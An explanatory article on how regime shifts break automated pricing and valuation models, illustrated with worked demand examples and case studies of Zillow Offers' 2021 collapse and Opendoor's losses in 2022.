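# Regime shifts and the failure of automated pricing models

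## What is a regime shift, and why does it break a pricing model?

Automated pricing is the use of software to decide what to charge or pay for something. Airlines price seats this way, online shops price goods, lenders set mortgage rates, banks value options and other derivatives, and some property companies decide how much to offer for a house. In nearly all of these cases, the software uses a statistical model fitted to records of past transactions. The model is useful as long as the market works roughly as it did when those transactions took place. A regime shift is a lasting change in how the market works. After one, the same software may keep producing prompt, exact prices that bear little relation to what buyers will now pay.

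### How an automated pricer works

Automated pricing works in a loop. The firm fits a model to past records, relating an outcome (units sold, the resale price of a house, whether a borrower repays) to what it can observe beforehand. For each new case, the software uses the model to forecast the outcome at each price the firm might set, and picks the price with the highest expected profit. The firm learns the actual outcome only after it has sold the seat, bought the house or lent the money, and then adds that outcome to the records for the next fit.

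*On Non-Stationary Dynamic Pricing* (Jiang and Zhao, 2026) describes the retail version, in which the seller sees some features of the customer and the product, posts a price, and then observes demand. The seller has to estimate how demand depends on price and these features while selling. Jiang and Zhao note that most research on this problem has assumed that this relation never changes.

The seller also learns little from each offer. *Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) considers the common case in which a purchase or refusal reveals only whether the buyer's value exceeded the posted price. If a buyer refuses a price of 25, the seller cannot tell whether that buyer would have paid 24 or refused even 5.

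### Stationarity, regimes and drift

A process is stationary if its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. In *All Change!*, Hendry and Pretis (2016) use a weaker working definition, which requires only a finite and constant mean and variance (textbook definitions also require the correlation between observations a fixed distance apart to stay constant). In a stationary economy, data from 1860–1895 would serve as well as data from 1960–1995. Hendry and Pretis think hardly any real series is stationary. The average age at death in London was around 45 in the 1860s and is close to 80 now, so a life insurer using the Victorian figures would badly misprice its policies.

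A regime is a period in which one stable set of statistical relations holds. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, write this down for a linear model:

$$y_t = x_t'\beta + z_t'\delta_j + u_t$$

Here $y_t$ is the outcome at time $t$, $x_t$ and $z_t$ are inputs, $u_t$ is random error, and $j$ labels the regime. The coefficients $\beta$ are the same in every regime, while $\delta_j$ changes at each break date, so $m$ breaks create $m+1$ regimes. Econometricians call a regime shift a "structural break". They call it partial if some coefficients stay the same and pure if they all change.

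A regime shift can be sudden or gradual. Jiang and Zhao cite the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the September 11 attacks as abrupt shocks to demand. Their examples of gradual drift are price sensitivity that changes over a product's life cycle and inflation that slowly reduces what people are willing to pay. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) adds relationships that change and then revert, and cases where the coefficients stay constant while the outcome becomes more uncertain. Drift that accumulates into a lasting change also counts as a regime shift, though nobody can date it. A single unusual week is not a regime shift, and the distinction matters for forecasting. Castle and Hendry (2019) show in *Seeing into the Future* that a moderate outlier disturbs forecasts only briefly, whereas overlooking a shift in level does far more serious damage.

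Machine-learning researchers use a broader term, distribution shift, for any difference between the data a model was fitted to and the data it is later used on. A distribution shift can occur without a regime shift, for example when a valuation model fitted to houses in Phoenix is used in Boston.

### A worked example

Suppose a seller has no costs and faces demand $q = 100 - 2p$, where $p$ is the price and $q$ the number of units sold. Revenue is $p(100-2p)$, which peaks at a price of 25. For any linear demand $q = a - bp$, the best price is $a/(2b)$, a formula Jiang and Zhao also give. Now suppose demand changes in one of two ways while the software keeps charging 25.

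| Demand | Units sold at 25 | Revenue at 25 | Best price | Revenue at best price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 - 2p$ (original) | 50 | 1,250 | 25 | 1,250 |
| $60 - 2p$ (fewer buyers at every price) | 10 | 250 | 15 | 450 |
| $100 - 4p$ (more price-sensitive buyers) | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 625 |

When demand falls to $60 - 2p$, revenue drops by 1,000. The seller would lose 800 of that even at the new best price, and the outdated model costs the other 200. That 200 is the seller's regret, the revenue lost compared with a seller who knew the true demand. When buyers become more price-sensitive, the seller could still earn 625, more than in the other case, but earns nothing at the old price. So the size of the downturn doesn't reliably show how much revenue the model loses. As long as sales stay at or above zero, the regret in one period is $b(p-p^*)^2$, where $p^*$ is the new best price, so doubling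 the pricing error quadruples the regret.

The same formula applies when demand rises. If demand becomes $140 - 2p$, the old price sells 90 units for 2,250, when a price of 35 would have earned 2,450. The regret is again 200, but nobody is likely to look for a fault because sales are at a record high.

A drop in sales also doesn't show the seller what has changed. Ten units sold at a price of 25 fit both $60 - 2p$ and $100 - 3.6p$, because a single point doesn't determine a line. Zero sales are even less informative, since any sufficiently steep demand curve would produce them. The seller has to try other prices to find out. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between charging the price that looks best and experimenting to improve later prices. A macroeconomic shock forces firms to do both quickly, cutting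 prices while they relearn what customers want.

### What can change

A pricing model can fail because of a change in the distribution of its inputs, $P(X)$, or in the distribution of the outcome given those inputs, $P(Y|X)$. It can also fail because the outcome takes a value the model cannot represent.

**Inputs outside their past range.** *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. This can be harmless if the new inputs resemble some of the old ones, but it becomes dangerous when the training data covered only part of the range. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025) gives an example in which a model fitted to one portion of the data cannot predict the rest. The seller above may have only charged prices between 20 and 30. The fitted line describes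 sales at those prices well, but at a price of 60 it forecasts sales of minus 20.

A change in $P(Y|X)$, the relation between $X$ and $Y$, is usually called concept shift. Both rows of the table where demand differs from the original are examples. Old data are harmful in this case because the more of them the firm includes in the next fit, the closer the estimate stays to a relation that no longer holds.

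Some regime shifts produce outcomes that a pricing model rules out by construction. A model built on the logarithm of a price cannot represent a price of zero or below, and some markets have produced such prices. Refitting the model does not help, because it needs a different form. The closest machine learning equivalent is the arrival of a new class of object that a classifier has no label for, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts as label shift. Label shift usually means something milder, where the mix of outcomes $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X|Y)$, the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same.

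Whether a shift counts as moved inputs or a changed relation depends partly on what the firm chose to measure. Suppose true demand is $q = 2I - 2p$, where $I$ is an index of buyers' income, and $I$ falls from 50 to 30. A model that includes income receives an unusual input but may still price correctly. If the model leaves income out, demand changes from $100 - 2p$ to $60 - 2p$ and nothing in the model's inputs explains why. Many shifts that look like a changed relation probably come from a variable that was left out of the model because it had never moved enough to matter.

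### Shocks, incentives and the model itself

Shifts also differ in their causes. Some come from events outside the market, such as a pandemic, and others from people changing their behaviour because their incentives have changed. The Lucas critique is the standard account of the second kind.

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) examines the large statistical models that economists used to compare government policies. These models predict next year's economy from its present state, policy, and a set of parameters $\theta$ estimated from past data. To compare policies, the economist changes the policy and holds $\theta$ fixed. But $\theta$ summarises people's decisions, which depended on the policy they expected. If the policy rule changes and people understand the change, they decide differently and $\theta$ changes. Lucas therefore writes it as $\theta(\lambda)$, a function of the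 policy rule $\lambda$. A model's good fit under the old rule is therefore no evidence about $\theta$ under a new one.

One of Lucas's examples, the investment tax credit, is close to a pricing problem because the credit works like a discount on machinery. Economists had estimated its effect by assuming that firms took every tax change to be permanent, but a firm that expects the discount to end has a reason to buy now. Using a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that if a credit is typically off for five years and on for one, switching it on would raise firms' desired capital by about 4.5 times as much as the assumption of a permanent credit implied. He thought realistic delays in investment would shrink that ratio somewhat.

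Shops can have the same problem. If a retailer's first few sales come as a surprise, its records show how customers respond to surprise sales. Once customers learn that there is a sale at the end of every month, they wait for it, and a model fitted to those records overstates what the shop can sell at full price. The same problem arose with mortgages when lenders could sell their loans on and so had less reason to screen borrowers.

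Lucas considered this problem fundamental for comparing policies but "of only occasional significance" for short-term forecasts, since forecasters keep adjusting their estimates as the parameters drift. Automated pricing involves both. For forecasting next week's sales at the usual price, frequent refitting may be enough. Forecasting sales under a pricing rule that customers have never encountered is a policy comparison, and a firm makes that comparison when it decides to let new software set its prices.

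The model's own output can change behaviour too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the activity it described. Some forecasts help cause the outcome they predict, as when a site predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, while others prevent it, as when drivers told that a road is clear all take it. House price predictions may be self-fulfilling. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) lists the estimates published by the American property site Zillow among predictions that directly affect the prices they predict.

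This makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. If a house would sell for 300,000 without a published estimate, but a site publishes 320,000, the buyer and seller might settle halfway, at 310,000. The site would then record an error of 10,000, when its real error was 20,000.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also describe when refitting works despite such feedback. Let $\epsilon$ measure how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. Repeated refitting settles on a stable model if $\epsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\gamma$ reflects how sharply the model's loss curves around its minimum and $\beta$ how sensitive the loss is to changes in the data. (This $\beta$ is not the regression coefficient used above.) A stable model is the best fit to the data that its own use generates, but those data cannot show whether another model might do better if it were used instead.

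### Why past accuracy says little about the next regime

The usual way to check a model is to fit it to part of the past data and see how well it predicts the rest. For the seller with demand $100 - 2p$, the model predicts sales of 50 at a price of 25, and the held-out records show about 50, so the model scores very well. It would score just as well if demand were about to fall to $60 - 2p$, change to $100 - 4p$, or stay the same, so no one can use the score to tell these cases apart. The check is still useful for rejecting models that would price badly even in an unchanged market. Splitting the data by date instead of at random is a better test, because the model then has to cope with whatever changed between the two periods, but it can only test the model against changes that have already happened.

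Castle and Hendry write that when unpredictable shifts in level occur, there is no necessary link between how well a model forecasts and how close it is to the truth. The model that was correct for the old data can forecast worse than an average of several cruder models. Its error bars are also suspect, because the formulas for them mostly assume that the model is right. The errors tend to persist in one direction, since many models have a long-run average built in and keep forecasting a return to it. Castle and Hendry show a series of eight-quarter-ahead forecasts of American output that stayed too optimistic from the start of the 2008 recession until near the trough.

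Before outcomes from the new regime come in, the firm can predict them only by making assumptions about the nature of the shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that no meaningful prediction is feasible without such assumptions.

### The commitment gap

The commitment gap is the time between an automated decision and the moment its outcome is known, and its length depends on what the firm is pricing. An online shopper accepts or refuses a price within minutes, and most returns arrive within a few weeks. A company that buys a house to resell it typically waits some months for repairs, a listing, a buyer and a closing. Airlines commonly open a flight for sale about eleven months ahead, and an airline that sells a seat cheaply that early may not know until close to departure whether somebody would have paid more. A mortgage can run for thirty years. Most end sooner, but it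 may still take several years to learn whether a batch of loans was priced properly.

Faster refitting only helps with decisions that haven't been made yet. Castle and Hendry state that no known method can protect against a shift that comes after the forecast. The longer the gap between buying and reselling, the more a firm will have bought at the old model's prices when the first bad result appears. A company that buys ten houses a day and resells each after a hundred days will own about a thousand by the time it first sells one at a loss, all bought at prices based on the old regime. Zillow's home-buying business, which failed in 2021, had this kind of exposure.

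## Why did Zillow's home-buying business fail in 2021?

Zillow runs the most visited property website in the United States and earns most of its profit from estate agents who advertise there. In 2018 it also began buying houses itself, through a service called Zillow Offers. An owner asked for an offer online, and Zillow used its valuation software to work out a cash price. If the owner accepted, Zillow bought the house, made light repairs and sold it again. Zillow was the second-largest of these "instant buyers", or iBuyers, after Opendoor, when it announced on 2 November 2021 that it would close the service.

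### A thin margin and a price forecast

Zillow Group's *Reported Consolidated Results* for the third quarter of 2021 break down the costs of the average home the company sold. The sale price was $386,772. Zillow had paid $354,482 for the home and spent $7,369 on repairs, $2,412 on holding costs such as taxes and utilities, $13,326 on selling it, and $2,102 on interest. That left $7,081, or 1.8% of the sale price.

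Because the margin was so thin, Zillow's profit depended on forecasting sale prices well. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Rich Barton, Zillow's co-founder and chief executive, and Allen Parker, its finance chief, said the business needed accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead. They had wanted Zillow to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker", earning a small margin on many sales whether the market rose or fell. The target was to stay within 200 basis points of breaking even, or about $7,700 on an average-priced house.

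Errors in forecasting the prices of individual houses mostly cancel out if they are independent and as often too high as too low, but an error about the whole market doesn't, because it shifts every forecast in the same direction. According to Zillow Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, the median error of the Zestimate (the value that Zillow publishes for each home) was 7.26% for homes that were not on the market. Although that is well above a 2% target, the average over 3,000 houses would be off by only about 0.2% if the errors were independent and followed a normal distribution centered on zero.

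### From the freeze to the closure

Zillow stopped buying homes in the first half of 2020 because of the pandemic. In May its economists publicly forecast that American house prices would fall by 2 to 3% by the end of the year, but prices rose. The forecast shows that even well-informed people badly misjudged the direction of the market, though a different model set Zillow's offers. Zillow was buying again in all its markets by early August, cautiously at first. It told shareholders that it bought 808 homes and sold 583 in the third quarter of 2020.

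Prices then rose faster than Zillow's models predicted. On a call with investors on the day of the closure, Parker said the company had decided to grow after a good first quarter in 2021, although its forecasts were not keeping up with prices (Zillow Group, 2021). In the second quarter its homes returned 576 basis points, nearly three times the upper limit of the target. This profit also came from a forecasting failure, since the houses sold for much more than Zillow had expected.

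Price growth slowed in the summer, although Parker still described the market as strong and an analyst on the call pointed out that most national indices were still going up. A slowdown alone can cause a loss. For example, a hypothetical house might be worth $350,000 today in a market where prices have been rising by 1.5% a month. A model that projects this growth forward would predict a sale price of about $371,500 in four months. If growth slows to 0.5% a month, the house sells for about $357,100. The company gets $14,400 less than planned, about 4% of the sale price, even though the house has gained value.

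Zillow was buying homes faster than ever in the third quarter of 2021. It bought 9,680, according to Michigan Public's *Zillow will stop buying and renovating homes*, twelve times as many as a year earlier. It sold 3,032, according to the company's filing, though some press reports give 3,036. Its stock of unsold homes roughly tripled in three months, to 9,790.

In October Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts for the rest of the year, citing a backlog of renovations (National Mortgage Professional, *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff*, 2021). On 1 November Bloomberg reported that Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). The next day Zillow announced that it would wind the business down and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It expected fourth-quarter returns of -500 to -700 basis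 points, a drop of about 1,200 from the second quarter (Zillow Group, 2021).

### How much Zillow lost

Press reports gave several figures for the loss in the third quarter. Most of them are correct but measure different things.

| Third quarter of 2021 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|
| $304 million | Write-down of homes that Zillow had not yet sold |
| $328 million | Net loss of the whole company, after profits from advertising |
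| $381 million | Loss of the Homes segment before interest, tax, depreciation and share-based pay |
| $422 million | Loss of the Homes segment before tax |

The last figure is the best measure of the home-buying business's loss that quarter, although the Homes segment also included a small title and escrow service. The segment lost $881 million before tax in 2021. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) gives a third-quarter charge of $540 million. This doesn't match the filings, and probably adds the write-down to the further $240 million to $265 million in losses that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter.

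The homes that Zillow sold in the third quarter made money, $7,081 each, as described above. Nearly all the losses were on the 9,790 houses it still owned, which it wrote down by about $31,000 each, or 7.5% of what they had cost. These losses came from the commitment gap. Zillow had held the homes it sold that quarter for an average of 74 days, and at the quarter's pace of about 105 purchases a day, it would buy nearly 7,800 more in that time.

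The gap also began before Zillow owned a house. Kahn reported that the company was under contract to buy another 8,200 homes. Most of the losses Zillow expected in the fourth quarter were on homes it had agreed to buy but had not yet paid for.

The write-down depended on forecasts, because accounting rules required Zillow to compare what each home had cost with its estimated selling price, less the cost of selling, and to record any shortfall immediately. Those estimates were too low. Zillow Group (2022) reported fourth-quarter write-downs of only $93 million, because homes were selling for more than it had expected in November. It also sold 8,353 homes, against a forecast of about 5,000. The average return before interest was still -619 basis points, so the business had a real problem. But Zillow had now forecast too low in the spring, too high in the summer and too low again in the autumn.

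### Repairs, forecasts, managers and sellers

Zillow first blamed a repair backlog, which was real, but the delay cost little compared with the loss. Homes revenue in the third quarter was $1.2 billion, below the roughly $1.45 billion the company had expected, and Parker admitted that Zillow had overestimated how quickly it could expand. Holding costs and interest came to about $61 a day for each house, so two extra months would have cost around $3,700, a small fraction of the $31,000 write-down per house. A delay can also hurt the owner if prices fall, but prices were generally still rising. In its announcement, Zillow attributed the write-down to the prices it had paid.

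By November Barton was blaming the market, saying that Zillow had been unable to predict prices accurately enough to make home buying a safe business. The market shift hurt other iBuyers too. According to Zillow's *Q3 2021 iBuyer Report*, the median markup between what iBuyers paid for a home and what they sold it for fell from 6.7% in the second quarter to 1.8% in the third. In several cities the typical home sold at a loss. Even without knowing when growth would slow, Zillow could have allowed for the possibility that record growth might not last by offering less for homes, though it would then have bought fewer of them.

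Kahn describes evidence that Zillow overpaid for homes. Analysts at Bank of America examined more than 300 homes that Zillow had bought and was trying to sell. In Austin, Zillow's purchase prices implied that the houses had gained 27% a year since their previous sale, while local prices had risen by an average of 6% a year over five years, according to a standard index. The implied gains were above 20% a year in six other cities, including Phoenix and Denver. Zillow had first listed the homes at about 5% more than it paid, then cut the asking prices by about 6%. The analysts estimated that Zillow would lose 2% on average if the homes sold at the reduced prices.

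These figures are consistent with a model that assumed the boom would continue, but they overstate the case. The sample included only unsold homes, and homes that Zillow had priced well had probably already sold. The 6% average also covers several years before the boom, and some of the 27% may reflect improvements made by previous owners. Parker's account is better evidence because he could see the forecasts. He said that the models lagged behind prices in the first half of the year, and that price growth then slowed sharply. After such a slowdown, a model that adjusts slowly, or one that staff have corrected upwards to catch up, tends to predict prices that are too high.

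Zillow's managers had a strong reason to buy more homes, because Barton believed that the business would make money consistently only at a much larger scale. When offers lag behind a rising market, sellers go elsewhere. Managers can respond by adding a few percent to every offer, but they may overpay if they keep doing so after price growth slows. Parker said that Zillow chose to buy faster while its forecasts were behind the market, but he did not say that anyone had raised offers above what the software recommended.

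Shareholders who sued Zillow in federal court in Seattle alleged that executives had added to the software's prices to win more houses, cut back on repairs and payments to contractors, and misled investors about why results were improving. In August 2024 the court certified the case as a class action, which allowed the shareholders to sue as a group but did not decide whether their claims were true. According to the filings, repair spending fell from $13,772 per home sold in the third quarter of 2020 to $7,369 a year later. This is consistent with the claim about repairs, though buyers in a hot market may also accept a house with less work done. The drop does not show whether anyone overrode the software's offers.

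Sellers may also have contributed. Bill Wheaton, a housing economist at MIT, told Michigan Public that owners know far more than an iBuyer about the faults of a house and the local market, and that those who sell to one tend to have houses that are hard to sell. *Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"* (Lichtendahl and Boatright, 2022), a business-school teaching case, gives this adverse selection as one possible cause of the failure. Suppose Zillow makes offers on ten houses, each worth $350,000, and the offers range from $315,000 to $385,000. If the owners know what their houses are worth, Zillow buys only the ones it offered too much for, even though its average offer was right. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it, so there was plenty of room for selection.

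Adverse selection existed from the start of the business, so it can't explain a sudden swing by itself, but it probably made this one worse. While Zillow's forecasts lagged behind prices, its offers were low and many owners would have refused them. Once the forecasts were too high, more owners would have accepted. Zillow would then have bought the most houses when it was overpaying by the most. Some of the jump in purchases could therefore have happened even if nobody had manually changed the offers.

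### Why Opendoor stayed open

Opendoor is a useful comparison because it was in the same business in the same months. The margins in the table are the share of revenue left after the costs of buying, repairing, holding and selling the homes, but before interest. The two companies define them slightly differently. Zillow's third-quarter margin comes from the average costs given earlier, and Opendoor (2021) reported the figures in the last column.

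| | Zillow | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought, third quarter | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Homes sold, third quarter | 3,032 | 5,988 |
| Unsold homes at the end of September | 9,790 | 17,164 |
| Margin, second quarter | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Margin, third quarter | 2.4% | 7.5% |

Like Zillow, Opendoor was buying far more homes than it sold, so rapid growth alone doesn't explain their different outcomes. Their margins on the homes they sold fell by almost the same amount, a little over three percentage points, but Opendoor's margin started about five points higher, so it could absorb the fall.

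The gap between the companies was wider for unsold homes. Writing down Opendoor's inventory by 7.5%, as Zillow did with its own, would have meant a charge of roughly $500 million. Opendoor reported a gross profit of $202 million after any write-downs, so its write-downs must have been much smaller. The slowdown reduced both companies' profits, but Zillow had evidently overpaid for the homes it still owned by much more than Opendoor had. Inman quotes the analyst Mike DelPrete, who wrote shortly before the closure that Zillow had "screwed up" and that Opendoor looked impressive in comparison.

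Opendoor's survival is weaker evidence than its margins, because buying and selling homes was its whole business and closing it would have meant closing the company. Zillow could fall back on its advertising and media segment, which earned $130 million before tax in the third quarter, and Barton told investors that Zillow did not have to put its own capital at risk. Opendoor also lost $57 million that quarter after all its costs, and 2021 was a fairly easy test because prices kept rising. It made heavy losses in 2022, when the market turned. The comparison rules out the claim that the 2021 shift would have made any iBuyer fail, but it can't show whether Opendoor had better forecasts, made more cautious offers or was luckier in the houses it bought.

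### Barton's refusal to blame black swans

A black swan is a rare and extreme event that past data gave people no reason to expect. In three and a half years, Zillow Offers had been through a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and a rise in prices that Barton called unprecedented, all of which he could have described as black swans. He told investors that Zillow could blame such events, adjust its models and carry on, but that it would be naive to assume nothing similar would happen again.

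Barton thought Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and its repair problems too, but not the problem of capital, because of how large the business would have to become. When the company included the errors it had seen in its plans for a business ten or twenty times the size, it found a high likelihood that the business would endanger the whole company at some point. Twenty times the third-quarter write-down is about $6.1 billion, more than the $5.8 billion Zillow had in shareholders' equity at the end of September.

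Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, also had commercial reasons for closing the business. Holding enough capital to absorb bad quarters would have reduced the return to shareholders, and further interruptions to repairs would have left Zillow exposed to price changes for longer. About 90% of serious sellers turned down its offers, and some of them came away annoyed with the brand.

Barton's explanation that the market was unpredictable was convenient for the people who had run Zillow Offers, because a decision to expand while their forecasts lagged would reflect worse on them. But his case for closing the business holds as long as errors of this size could happen again, whether the market, the model or the managers caused them. A smaller business would have put less at risk, but Barton did not believe it could make a consistent profit while offering sellers a fair price.

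## How do automated home valuations perform when the market turns?

An automated valuation model (AVM) is software that estimates a property's value from past sales, listings and property features. Zillow's home-buying service relied on such estimates, and much of the mortgage industry uses them too. According to Brookings' *Governing Automated Valuation Models* (2023), American lenders sometimes use an AVM instead of a human appraiser, and federal agencies have allowed more lending to depend on AVMs.

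### How an AVM values a house

The traditional method uses comparable sales. *Vision-based Real Estate Price Estimation* (2017) describes this as a form of nearest-neighbour regression, in which the software finds the most similar houses that have sold and bases its estimate on their prices. This method needs plenty of accurate sales records.

Hedonic regression prices a house by its features. A simple version is

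$$\log P_{it} = \alpha_t + x_i'\beta + u_{it}$$

where $P_{it}$ is the price of house $i$ in month $t$, $x_i$ lists features such as size, age and location, and $\beta$ gives the value of each feature. The term $\alpha_t$ is the level of the whole market that month. Whatever the model cannot explain, such as a smelly basement or an eager buyer, goes into $u_{it}$.

A repeat-sales index uses only houses that have sold at least twice. If a house hasn't changed between a sale in month $s$ and another in month $t$, its features cancel out when we subtract one price from the other:

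$$\log P_{it} - \log P_{is} = \alpha_t - \alpha_s + u_{it} - u_{is}$$

Enough pairs of sales produce an index that estimates the market level in each month. The AVM then scales a house's last sale price by the change in the index since that sale. If a house sold for $300,000 when the index stood at 150, and the index is now 200, the estimate is $400,000.

*The Architecture of Trust* (2025) traces a move from hedonic models to machine learning in the 2000s and more recently to neural networks. A common choice is gradient-boosted trees, which add together many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the ones before. These models can find that a garage adds more value in one neighborhood than in another without anyone specifying it. But $\alpha_t$ changes when the market turns, and none of these methods can measure it for a month whose sales are not yet in the data.

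### Why the estimates lag

A buyer and seller agree on a price when they sign the contract, but the sale usually closes a month or two later. Mortgage News Daily's *Building a Better House Price Index With MLS Data* notes that it typically takes another long delay after closing for the sale to appear in the public record. Many indexes then average several months of sales to reduce noise. The S&P/Case-Shiller index, the best-known American repeat-sales index, uses a three-month average.

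These delays also make prices look more predictable than they are. Anenberg and Laufer (2017), in *A More Timely House Price Index*, dated each sale by its contract instead of its closing, and found that the use of closing dates helps explain why ordinary indexes tend to keep moving in the same direction. Homes that close in June went under contract over several earlier months, so a sudden fall in May enters the index gradually. A model fitted to that index may therefore overestimate how well past price changes predict future ones.

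Fewer homes also sell in a downturn, so an AVM has to rely on older sales or on a smaller, noisier sample. Opendoor told shareholders that the annual rate of existing-home sales in the United States fell by nearly 35% over 2022, to 4 million in December. When an owner refuses a low bid, no sale is recorded, so recorded prices can stay high even though the market has already weakened.

### A valuation is not a forecast

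A valuation estimates what a house would sell for today. A company that buys a house to resell it needs a forecast of what the house will sell for later. Even a valuation requires a short forecast, because the latest sales data are already some months old.

Suppose house prices have been rising by 2% a month, and on the date of the latest data they start falling by 1% a month. A model that extrapolates the old trend would value a $400,000 house at $400,000 × 1.02⁶ = $450,500 six months later. The house would sell for $400,000 × 0.99⁶ = $376,600, so the estimate is 19.6% too high. Only $23,400 of the $73,900 gap comes from the fall in price. The other $50,500 comes from extrapolating the earlier growth.

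The obvious alternative is to assume that prices stay where they were at the latest data. That reduces the damage if the market turns but is costly if it doesn't:

| Months after the latest data | Extrapolated value, market turns | Unchanged value, market turns | Unchanged value, growth continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.2% too high | 2.0% too high | 3.9% too low |
| 6 | 19.6% too high | 6.2% too high | 11.2% too low |

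An iBuyer whose offers are 11% too low will buy very few houses.

### What the median error hides

Companies usually report an AVM's accuracy as a median absolute error, which treats an estimate that is 7% too high the same as one that is 7% too low. This measure therefore can't distinguish errors on individual houses ($u_{it}$), which mostly cancel out over a portfolio, from an error in $\alpha_t$, which doesn't cancel out.

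The median error reveals little about a portfolio's total error. Suppose an AVM values 1,000 houses worth $400,000 each, with a median error of 7% and errors normally distributed around zero. Two months after the turn in the example, every valuation is 6.2% too high on top of its random error. The median error rises only to about 8.3%, which could be mistaken for normal monthly variation. But the portfolio is now overvalued by about $25 million, whereas before the turn its total error would typically have been about $1 million.

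The average signed error would show the problem clearly, rising from about zero to 6.2%. It is a better warning sign, but it still requires sales from after the turn, so it can't detect the problem early.

### Errors around the 2007, 2020 and 2022 turns

The available studies of the downturn that began in 2007 mostly concern indexes and appraisals. Anenberg and Laufer (2014) studied three large metropolitan areas from 2008 to 2012 and found that list prices showed changes in the Case-Shiller index several months before they were published. A valuation tied to the published index would have been several months out of date.

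Human appraisers were not a safe alternative. In *Collateral Misreporting in the RMBS Market*, Kruger and Maturana (2017) found that appraisals for securitized mortgages, which lenders had bundled and sold to investors, exceeded automated valuation model (AVM) values 60% of the time and were 5% too high on average. An AVM that lags the market in a boom would also fall below a fair appraisal, so a gap alone doesn't prove that the appraiser was wrong. But they also found that 45% of appraisals for purchase loans exactly matched the purchase price, and that the appraisal bias predicted which loans would become delinquent.

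The worry in 2020 was that published estimates and sale prices might influence each other in a way that amplified a shock. In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu used updates to Zillow's algorithm as a natural experiment and found that this feedback loop exists. One version of the study also examined the declaration of a national emergency in March 2020 and found no evidence that Zillow's published estimates had spread the initial shock. The researchers suggest that limits built into the algorithm helped, as did users trusting it less when sales contradicted it. This result is reassuring about feedback, but because the 2020 freeze was brief, the result doesn't show how the estimates would perform in a lasting fall.

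The most detailed evidence comes from property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county revalues a third of its area each year and freezes those values until the next revaluation. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) tracks the same type of gradient-boosted model as the county applied it to different areas in different years. In the southern suburbs, a repeat-sales index for the cheapest fifth of neighborhoods rose by 24% in 2021 and 19% in 2022, but by only 4% in 2023, the year the county issued new values. Those values were too high relative to sale prices where growth had been fastest. A neighborhood whose prices had risen 10 percentage points a year faster than another's had values about 3.4% higher relative to sale prices.

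In Chicago in 2021, where growth continued, the error went the other way, by about 8% for the same difference in past growth. A firm checking the model there would have concluded that it needed to raise its valuations in fast-growing areas, but doing so would have made valuations in the southern suburbs less accurate. Prices in those suburbs had only stopped rising so fast, so this is a mild test of how the model handles a market turn.

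Liu also built two models, a simple hedonic regression and a boosted-tree model, to test whether machine learning itself was at fault. Both used the same inputs and three years of sales. The boosted-tree model was more accurate in three of the four years from 2019 to 2022, by at most about one percentage point. In 2023 its average error was 26.6%, against 25.9% for the hedonic model. This fits the idea that a flexible model follows a recent trend more closely and makes larger errors when that trend breaks. But the difference is small relative to the total error, it comes from a single break, and neither model is the one the county used, so it isn't a strong reason to prefer simple models.

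### Opendoor in 2022

Opendoor faced a harder test in 2022, when prices fell. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates by three percentage points in less than five months, and Opendoor reported that monthly price growth in its markets fell from 3% in early May to -1% by mid-July. This swing was larger than the one in the example above, although it took about ten weeks and was partly seasonal.

Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022. It wrote down its homes by $573 million, or about $34,000 for each of the 16,873 it still owned, slightly more per home than Zillow a year earlier. Its margin before interest fell to -0.7%, from 7.5% in the same quarter of 2021. Opendoor had expected the market to slow, according to The Real Deal's *Opendoor posts 1b loss as market slowed faster than expected* (2022), but the fall was "much faster and sharper" than its forecast.

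Opendoor chose to take some of the loss. National Mortgage News' *Opendoor writes down home inventory by $573 million in slump* reports that the company cut prices to sell homes faster, which made the quarter worse than it had predicted. Waiting for higher prices would have kept more money exposed to a falling market.

Opendoor reported a gross profit of $667 million for 2022, despite a gross loss of $425 million in the third quarter. It must have made about $1 billion in gross profit in the first half, when homes it had bought earlier sold during the boom. Those profits would have given the company little reason in June to think its pricing was dangerous. After its other costs, Opendoor ended the year with a net loss of $1.4 billion. The turn hurt more than one company's software. Opendoor's smaller rival Offerpad lost $148.6 million after making $6.5 million in 2021, as Real Estate News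 (2023) reported.

### Opendoor in 2026

After 2022 Opendoor protected itself with high spreads, offering less for each house to leave more room for error. This worked for the homes it bought, which Opendoor said were beating its expectations by early 2023, but low offers attract few sellers. Its purchases fell from 34,962 homes in 2022 to 8,241 in 2025.

Kaz Nejatian, who became chief executive in September 2025, reversed this approach. In Opendoor's *Q3 2025 Open House* (2025), he rejected "charging high spreads and hoping the macro saves us". The company would instead buy more homes, price them better and resell them sooner. It has also expanded a product that ties up less of its own money in each home. Both changes limit its exposure to a market turn, even one it fails to predict.

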